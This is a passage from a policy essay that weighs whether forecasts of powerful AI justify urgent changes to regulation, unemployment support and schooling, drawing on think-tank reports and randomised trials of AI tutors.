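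| Resilience and institutional reform (Kapoor and colleagues) | Makes sense, with less hurry | Makes sense, and is close to what they expect |
| Targeted workforce policy (Brookings) | Makes sense | Makes sense |

The last column assumes that people who fear losing control of AI are right about the danger. Someone who rejects that view has no reason to support a pause, however fast AI advances.

### Who gains from urgency

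Some critics distrust the forecasts because AI companies make them. When an AI company warns that AI will soon do most people's work, the warning also advertises AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

Anthropic's staff don't all sound alike, however. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, who leads the company's economic research, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July. The company let him publish this finding even though it was inconvenient. But the headline goes too far, since a finding about the present doesn't show that Amodei's prediction about the future was wrong.

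An AI company's financial interest in a forecast is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Warnings also invite regulation that could cost the company money. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they have brought accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. Readers can discount a company's estimate to allow for bias. If they cut it from 50 percent to 15 percent, the measure in the first example is still worth its cost.

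Karpf's criticism is stronger on its main concern, who gets to decide. A company may sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer rules that suit it. That is a reason to have public regulators and outside evaluators, so distrust of AI companies often supports more government action. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes that voluntary action by companies can't replace a government response that holds them all to the same standard.

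Critics also argue that talk of inevitability discourages people from choosing a different future. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation changes what is profitable. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had already argued that the ambition to build machines that outperform people diverts effort from tools that help people work together and concentrates power among engineers.

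The usual reply is that a forecast can be conditional. Lifland and colleagues predict superhuman AI researchers in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development. In *How AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) reports that an economist at Anthropic likewise described the company's scenarios for 2030 as not predetermined. This reply works only for careful forecasts. People who call for urgent action must believe that it can change something, so they weaken their argument if they describe the outcome as inevitable. They can still consistently believe that powerful AI is coming whatever we do and that its effects depend on us.

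Some critics think distant harms distract people from present ones. The linguist Emily Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies and traces how the idea has influenced where money goes. On this view, a law against superintelligence could use up months of legislators' time on something imaginary while employers use faulty software to reject job applicants.

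It is fair to worry that distant harms will take legislators' limited time away from present ones. But some of the supposedly distant harms may be close. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Amodei's worry, from September 2026, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many measures also help with both present and future harms. For example, making companies liable for harm they carelessly cause covers a biased hiring program today and a more dangerous system later. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* warns that a movement which refuses to engage with AI's future leaves others to decide it. Critics who care most about present harms therefore have a reason to join the argument about future ones, if only to influence the resulting policies.

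### The race with China

People who agree that AI will soon be extremely powerful can draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Some want strict regulation because the technology is dangerous. Others oppose regulation because China might develop it first. Both groups appeal to urgency, but they disagree mostly about which outcome would be worse and which policy would prevent it.

Amodei takes both dangers seriously. He rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China in other ways, such as controls on chip exports. How much caution the lead allows depends partly on how long it is. If America were nine months ahead, a waiting period that delayed its companies by two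 to five months would use up between a fifth and a little over half of that lead. A three-year pause would use up all of it, unless China paused too or its developers had been relying on American advances that they could no longer copy.

The same problem exists between companies. Downes quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory would change which company leads but wouldn't create the wider discussion that is missing. This is a good reason not to expect much from one company's restraint, but it is a poor argument against a law covering all American companies or an agreement that includes China. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* make this point when they say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

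An agreement would need a way for each side to check on the other, and nobody has yet shown that this would work for AI. But those who cite China as a reason to go faster should also accept that the race adds to the danger. If each government skips safety tests because it fears the other will, both may end up with less safe systems and no lasting advantage. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

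### Policies that wait for a trigger

Legislators who can't agree on a forecast might still agree on what to do if it comes true. They can pass a law now that takes effect only if a published statistic passes a set threshold. This keeps much of the benefit of waiting, because the government pays for the policy only if the harm appears, and it avoids a long debate during a crisis.

The best-known plan of this kind for AI is Anthropic's framework of June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), unemployment was then 4.3 percent.

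| Unemployment | What Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state, help for the worst-hit industries, possible rules to slow job losses |
| Unprecedented | New taxes and lasting income support, perhaps including a basic income |

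Anthropic does not specify the highest level. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises it as unemployment above historical peaks, but legislators would have to specify which peak, because in the United States that could mean about 15 percent, as in April 2020, or about 25 percent, as in 1933.

Some measures have to start before a trigger is met. Anthropic wants to start the investment accounts before any disruption is visible, because they need time to grow. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years but only about $1,160 in three. The accounts would do little for someone who lost a job in 2029, even if Congress created them now.

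Triggers can also come too late. At the pace of the recession that began in 2007, unemployment would take about 26 months to rise from today's 4 percent to 10 percent. Ordinary benefits last at most 26 weeks in most states, so someone who lost a job in the first month could spend well over a year without them before the extension began. A trigger based on the rise in unemployment, say one percentage point, would start the extension after four or five months. It would cause more false alarms, but these aren't very costly if the payments stop when unemployment falls.

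A national average can also hide severe local unemployment. If unemployment were 12 percent in a state with 3 percent of the country's workers, and 4 percent everywhere else, the national rate would be 4.2 percent. State triggers would detect this, but Anthropic notes that the existing programme, which extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, can start late and unevenly.

The most serious weakness of an unemployment trigger is that AI could do great harm without raising unemployment much. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, unemployment in 2030 is still below even the lowest threshold. In the version of their extreme scenario where pay adjusts immediately, office workers' wages collapse but unemployment stays below normal, so the trigger would never fire. Anthropic recognises that people might keep their jobs while their pay gets worse, and recommends also watching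 wages, labour force participation and the labour share. But if officials merely watch these numbers, somebody still has to persuade Congress to act. To start support automatically, a law would need to specify a threshold, such as a 5 percent fall in pay in cognitive occupations relative to other pay.

Officials also can't tell from the unemployment rate why people are out of work. The cause hardly matters for unemployment benefits, since a laid-off worker needs the money regardless, but it matters a lot for rules that slow automation, which could make an ordinary recession worse by preventing firms from cutting costs. Officials would also have to judge whether the change was temporary. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make matters worse if the demand for human work had fallen permanently, because they tie income to employment.

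Unemployment is also useless as a warning that people might lose control of AI, since a dangerous model could appear while everyone still had a job. The trigger for policy against that danger has to be something about the AI itself. Amodei would let the government block models that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports giving it that power but expects contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He is more optimistic about capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but somebody would still have to choose a cap low enough to have an effect but not so low that it stopped harmless research.

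## Deciding whether a forecast justifies urgent change in education

A government can start paying an unemployed person within weeks, but a child who starts school this year won't look for a full-time job for at least twelve years. Anyone who redesigns schools around AI therefore relies on a long-range forecast, even if they don't state it. Several governments and international organisations have still called for quick reform.

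### From capability to curriculum

On April 23, 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI education, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025). The order bases its policy on the claim that AI is "rapidly transforming the modern world", and calls for teaching young people about AI early to develop "an AI-ready workforce". Trump gave the Education Secretary 90 days to issue guidance on spending federal grants on AI in schools, and the Labor Secretary 120 days to start expanding apprenticeships in AI-related occupations.

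Estonia had announced its own programme, AI Leap, two months earlier. In *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, 2025), President Alar Karis argues that AI "has permanently changed the world" and that schools must adapt, like every other sector. The plan was to give 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 free access to leading AI applications from September 2025.

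The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has argued for change in education several times. *What should teachers teach and students learn* warns that the changes "could be significant and fast" and asks policymakers to look beyond small adjustments. A longer OECD report predicts that future jobs will require creativity, critical thinking and a willingness to collaborate. In June 2026 the OECD published a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. It had argued in *New AI Literacy Framework to Equip Youth in an Age of AI* that few education systems teach students to use AI safely, which could leave future generations underprepared.

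UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025) collects 21 essays whose authors often disagree. George Siemens, who studies learning technology, concludes that "it is time for a new system of learning." Ilkka Tuomi asks why people will need education at all if knowledge becomes a commodity.

Each of these arguments needs an assumption that its author doesn't defend at length:

| Source | Claim about AI | Recommendation | What else has to be true |
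|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register | It is reshaping how people live and work | Teach all students about AI from an early age | What they learn will still be useful when they start work |
| Estonian Ministry of Education and Research | It has changed the world permanently | Give students AI tools and train their teachers | Employers will want people who use AI well |
| OECD, on future jobs | It will become even more powerful | Develop creativity, critical thinking and collaboration | AI will stay worse than people at these |
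| OECD, on curricula | It may soon change how people carry out tasks | Rethink what schools teach | Officials can tell in time what will matter |
| Siemens, in UNESCO | It can already write the essays that schools set | Build a new system of learning | The new system will be better than the old one |
| Tuomi, in UNESCO | It is making knowledge a commodity | Help students take part in society and live meaningful lives | The public will pay for schools that don't promise jobs |

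AI Leap depends on the premise being false, or at least on employers being slow to act on it. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes AI Leap as spreading the idea that AI will not replace jobs. On the AI Leap website, co-founder Linnar Viik predicts that future jobs will go to people who are better at using AI, not to AI itself.

### Three incompatible lessons

People who expect very capable AI have drawn at least three conclusions about schools. One is that schools should teach everyone to use AI now. This makes sense as long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone. If AI outperforms people at virtually all cognitive tasks, that advantage may disappear. People don't check a calculator's long division by hand, for example, because they would add more mistakes than they caught.

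Another conclusion is that schools should teach whatever AI can't do. This usually includes creativity and critical thinking, but both are cognitive, so under the premise of superhuman AI, AI would be better at them too. In 2013 Frey and Osborne treated creative intelligence as one of the main barriers to automation, and within ten years anyone could use AI to generate pictures and poems. A school that took the premise seriously would have to prepare students for work that is physical, or that customers or the law reserve for people. That would mean more lessons in nursing and carpentry, which the OECD report doesn't recommend.

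The third conclusion is that the case for school should rest on citizenship and understanding instead of jobs, and that teaching should serve those aims. At an OECD workshop in September 2024, seven American specialists in science education considered a future in which AI exceeds human experts at all scientific reasoning. They agreed that schools should produce "competent outsiders", people who can follow and question scientific claims without being scientists. They wanted students to spend less time copying what professional scientists do and more time on questions such as how something works and how people know that.

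Of the three conclusions, only this one would still make sense if the premise came true. But it doesn't depend on the premise, since the specialists had been recommending similar goals for years. They also saw a risk that if science became a liberal art, governments would give it less money than subjects that promise economic growth.

The premise of superhuman AI is not enough to determine what a school should teach. Someone also has to decide what school is for, and people disagreed about that long before AI.

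### The class of 2038

A child who starts school at 6 in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2038 and turn 67 in 2087. Suppose a country decides in 2027 to rewrite its curriculum around the jobs of an AI economy. If it takes two years to write the new curriculum and two more to train teachers and produce textbooks, the first lessons will start in 2031.

| Age in 2026 | Leaves school | Years under the new curriculum |
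|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2038 | 7 |
| 10 | 2034 | 3 |
| 14 | 2030 | 0 |

If AI outperforms experts before 2030, today's six-year-old will be at most ten and won't yet have had the first of those lessons. A reform meant to prepare the child for office work would then come too late, because AI could do the work at least eight years before the child applied for it. If AI still doesn't outperform experts when the child is an adult, ordinary knowledge will keep its value, because employers will still need people who understand accounts or chemistry, if only to notice an AI's mistakes.

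In some intermediate cases, ordinary knowledge is useful for at least the first part of a career. AI might overtake experts in 2045, after the child has had seven years of ordinary work. Or it might overtake them in 2029 while firms and institutions take decades to respond, so that many of today's jobs would still exist in 2038.

Skill at using AI would also be useful, but teaching it to a six-year-old is a poor way to prepare them for a job. The child will be in school for twelve years, three times as long as ChatGPT has existed. Nobody knows what AI products will look like in 2038, and an adult can learn to use a new one in a few weeks. AI Leap largely avoids this problem because it began with older students. Those who started it in grade 11 will leave school in 2027, when the tools they practised on will still be fairly current.

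The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a school replaces half of its maths lessons with something students enjoy more. If maths turns out to be worthless at work, each student gains one unit of well-being from the change. If it keeps its value, each student loses five. The change is worthwhile only if the chance that maths becomes worthless is above five in six, or about 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but the loss is larger than the gain because it is much easier to take up a hobby at 25 than to make up for years of missed maths. Siemens mentions schools that have cut academic work to two hours a day and spend the rest on human and relational skills. Their students lose nothing if they learn as much in two hours as they used to in a full day, which schools can check with tests.

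Some reforms would be useful whether or not AI overtakes experts soon:

| Reform | If AI outperforms experts before 2030 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure every child reads, writes and calculates well | Helps people question what AI tells them | Most jobs require it |
| Teach students to judge evidence and know when to trust AI | Helps voters and patients | Helps workers as well |
| Test what students can do without AI | Shows teachers who is learning | Also lets employers trust grades |
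| Make it cheap for adults to return to study | Gives people without work something worthwhile to do | Helps workers change occupation |
| Help young people into a first job | Softens the blow for those affected first | Helps in any weak job market |
| Teach young children to use particular AI products | Little use for jobs | Out of date before they leave school |
| Cut academic subjects to make room for job skills | Little use for jobs | Costs students knowledge they need |

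The first five rows pass and the last two don't. Adult education looks especially promising because AI may shorten some training. On the podcast 3 Takeaways, the economist David Autor suggested that better tools could let more people do work that now requires deep expertise, with fewer years in school. If so, a person who guessed wrong at 18 could retrain in less time at 35. On first jobs, *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) describes Rachel Lipson's case for helping early-career workers even if AI's effect on employment turns out to be limited.

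### If AI does the junior work

Schools and universities provide only part of an expert's education. The rest comes from junior jobs, and those may be the first jobs AI can do.

Before Furman chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, he was a junior member of its staff under President Clinton, writing short memos on new data and helping with speeches for the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. He thinks AI, directed by people like Stiglitz and Yellen, could now do 95 percent of that job. The other 5 percent was looking after Stiglitz on trips, which once included getting him a new tie after a spill. AI couldn't do Furman's later job as chair, because a chair mostly attends meetings, briefs the President and testifies to Congress.

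Furman doesn't think seniority protects people. He expects most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, to be safer than some senior economists at his old office, because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions. But he also writes that he wouldn't be the person he is today without his junior job and the mentorship that came with it. If AI had written the memos in the 1990s, he might not have become chair.

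Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who once worked for Furman, made this objection when his original remark appeared. Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, quotes her list of what Furman's staff went on to do, such as founding the Yale Budget Lab and running economic policy at the Treasury. "No model does that," she wrote. The list shows that the council employed future leaders, but not how much the council taught them, since many were headed for successful careers anyway.

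Sahm later gave a different reason for keeping junior staff, in a column that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) summarises in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战*. She argues that the council's most valuable work is stopping bad ideas, and that newcomers are often the best at noticing them because they haven't yet absorbed everything the profession believes. Her example is a 1960s plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, which the economist Kenneth Arrow opposed in a memo while on the council's staff. This would make juniors useful now, not just as future seniors. It is a good argument for keeping some inexperienced people on staff, but it doesn't establish how many.

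Casey Mulligan, who worked at the council under President Trump, reported the opposite of what Furman expects. After he built AI tools at two federal offices, economic research became faster and better, and the offices needed more economists to meet the extra demand. Two offices aren't much evidence, and Irwin doesn't say how many of the new economists were juniors.

The title of an essay by Harker (2026), *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, suggests why employers might stop training people even if they will need experts later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year for work it could buy elsewhere for $50,000. Training that person costs $10,000 a year, or $50,000 over five years. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the cost of training rises to $55,000 a year, or $275,000 over five years. If half the trainees then leave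 for competitors, the firm has spent $550,000 for each one who stays. It would do better to hire experts trained elsewhere, but other firms have the same reason not to train them.

The resulting shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts who each work for 25 years, so 40 retire every year, and each new expert needs five years of training. If employers stopped hiring trainees at the start of 2027, those already in training would keep replacing the retirees until about 2032. By 2040 roughly a third of the experts would be gone, and employers who started hiring trainees again that year would wait until 2045 for the first replacements.

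If fewer young people are trained because AI can do junior work, the harm depends on how long AI remains unable to do senior work. If that gap lasts two years, AI will be able to fill the senior vacancies, but if it lasts twenty, the profession will run short of people who can tell whether the AI is right. Anna Wong, an economist at Bloomberg, imagined a future in which AI replaces ageing experts because too few young people have been trained, and called it "a disaster waiting to happen". Even if the AI did the work better, people would be unable to judge its work and so would depend on whoever controlled it.

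According to Fortune (2026), Federal Reserve researchers have proposed taxing the profits from automation and subsidising firms that create more tasks for entry-level workers. The subsidy addresses the right problem, since each firm gains from training that others pay for. But a firm could collect it by giving juniors pointless tasks that teach them little. Two other options would work even if juniors' work lost much of its market value. A government could pay for the training itself, as the United States already does for many hospital doctors. Trainees could also practise on simulated cases, as pilots do, and AI could write the cases and comment on the answers.

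### Trials of learning with AI

Practising with AI doesn't always teach people much. In January 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Researchers let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did not finish the work significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

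Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found similar harm in a larger experiment at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). They randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand students in all, to practise maths over four sessions with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only books and notes, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. When everyone then took an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books and notes, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as the books group. In a class that would normally average 60 marks, a 17 percent drop means an average of about 50.

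Those students didn't realise they had learned less. A school that judged the chatbot by homework marks or students' opinions of it would have concluded that it was a success.

Other trials found large benefits. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, and switched the order for half of them. The students typically learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson, in less time. The in-class lesson was a good one, built around discussion and problem-solving. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students immediately afterwards, so it can't show how much they remembered a month later.

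In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone (2025) tested an after-school programme in which secondary students practised English with a chatbot twice a week for six weeks, guided by teachers. Their scores on a final test rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to put an average student ahead of 62 percent of the comparison group. But the comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours with a teacher.

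AI can also help teachers. In a trial with 900 human tutors, Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford (2024) gave some of them an AI that suggested what to say next to their students. These tutors' students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. This suggests one way to train juniors if tutors keep their new habits without the AI, which the trial didn't test.

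All four school and university trials used AI from 2023 or 2024, so current models might give better explanations, but they might also be better at doing students' homework. In the Turkish trial, both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions and the notes teachers had supplied. Whether students learned less depended on these design choices, and a more capable model wouldn't have changed that.

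These results therefore have almost no bearing on the premise. A program can be an excellent maths tutor without coming close to the best mathematicians, and an AI that outperformed every mathematician could still harm learning by giving students the answers. A head teacher would be mistaken to cite the Harvard trial as evidence that AI will soon replace experts, or the Turkish trial as evidence that it won't.

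### The case against hurry

Some critics of urgent change don't doubt that AI is powerful. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University, argues in *On the Limits of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Education* (2024) that statistical models capture only some of what happens between a teacher and a class. He worries that schools will reorganise themselves to suit the software, and wants a slower discussion. Ben Williamson, Alex Molnar and Faith Boninger went further in *Time for a Pause* (2024), urging schools to stop adopting AI until there is effective public oversight.

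In the UNESCO collection, Emily Bender argues that schools needn't accept AI as inevitable, and that a few companies are gaining too much influence over public education. Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability, similarly wants educators to resist wholesale adoption until teachers, students and communities have a real say in it. Companies have a stake in these decisions. OpenAI helped build the app that Estonian schools now use, and students who grow up with a product may later pay for it.

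*A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, published by Brookings in January 2026, is the broadest review. It draws on over 400 studies and consultations with more than 500 people in 50 countries, including students, parents and teachers. It concludes that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits, mainly because students may let it do their thinking for them. The Turkish trial supports that concern. But much of the report describes what people fear could happen, and consultations can't measure how often it does.

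The usual reply is that waiting is also a choice. At the launch of AI Leap, Viik said that schools "cannot ignore or ban new technologies", and an OpenAI executive pointed out that millions of students already used ChatGPT. If a school does nothing, its students will probably use an ordinary chatbot at home, the kind that lowered exam scores in Turkey. Families who can afford a good tutor will buy one, and the others will fall behind.

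That is a strong argument against ignoring AI in schools. A school can't wait until 2030 to decide whether to accept essays that students may not have written. But it is a much weaker argument for rewriting the whole curriculum, because students gain nothing from a rushed guess about the jobs of 2038. It is also not an argument against Williamson's pause, which concerns what schools buy. A school doesn't have to buy anything to set more work in class or explain to students why copying answers harms them.

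Estonia is an example of acting quickly but fairly carefully. Teachers got access to the tools before students did, and 71 percent had activated their accounts by March 2026, according to Apolitical. About half of the 20,000 students were using the new platform in May, the education minister told Politico in an interview reported by Fintech Baltic. Euronews (2026) describes a strategy of constant monitoring, with the freedom to change course if something fails. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the head of the programme compares the work to "building a plane while it's flying".

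These figures measure use, not learning, and the Turkish students also used their chatbot a great deal. Finding out whether students are learning more requires comparing them with similar students who don't have the app. That is difficult in Estonia now that the app has reached nearly all of its 154 upper secondary schools. A country of the same size that hasn't begun could choose half of its schools at random to start a year before the rest, then test all students without AI at the end of that year. If a tenth of the variation in scores is between schools, such a trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, half the size of the effect in Nigeria.
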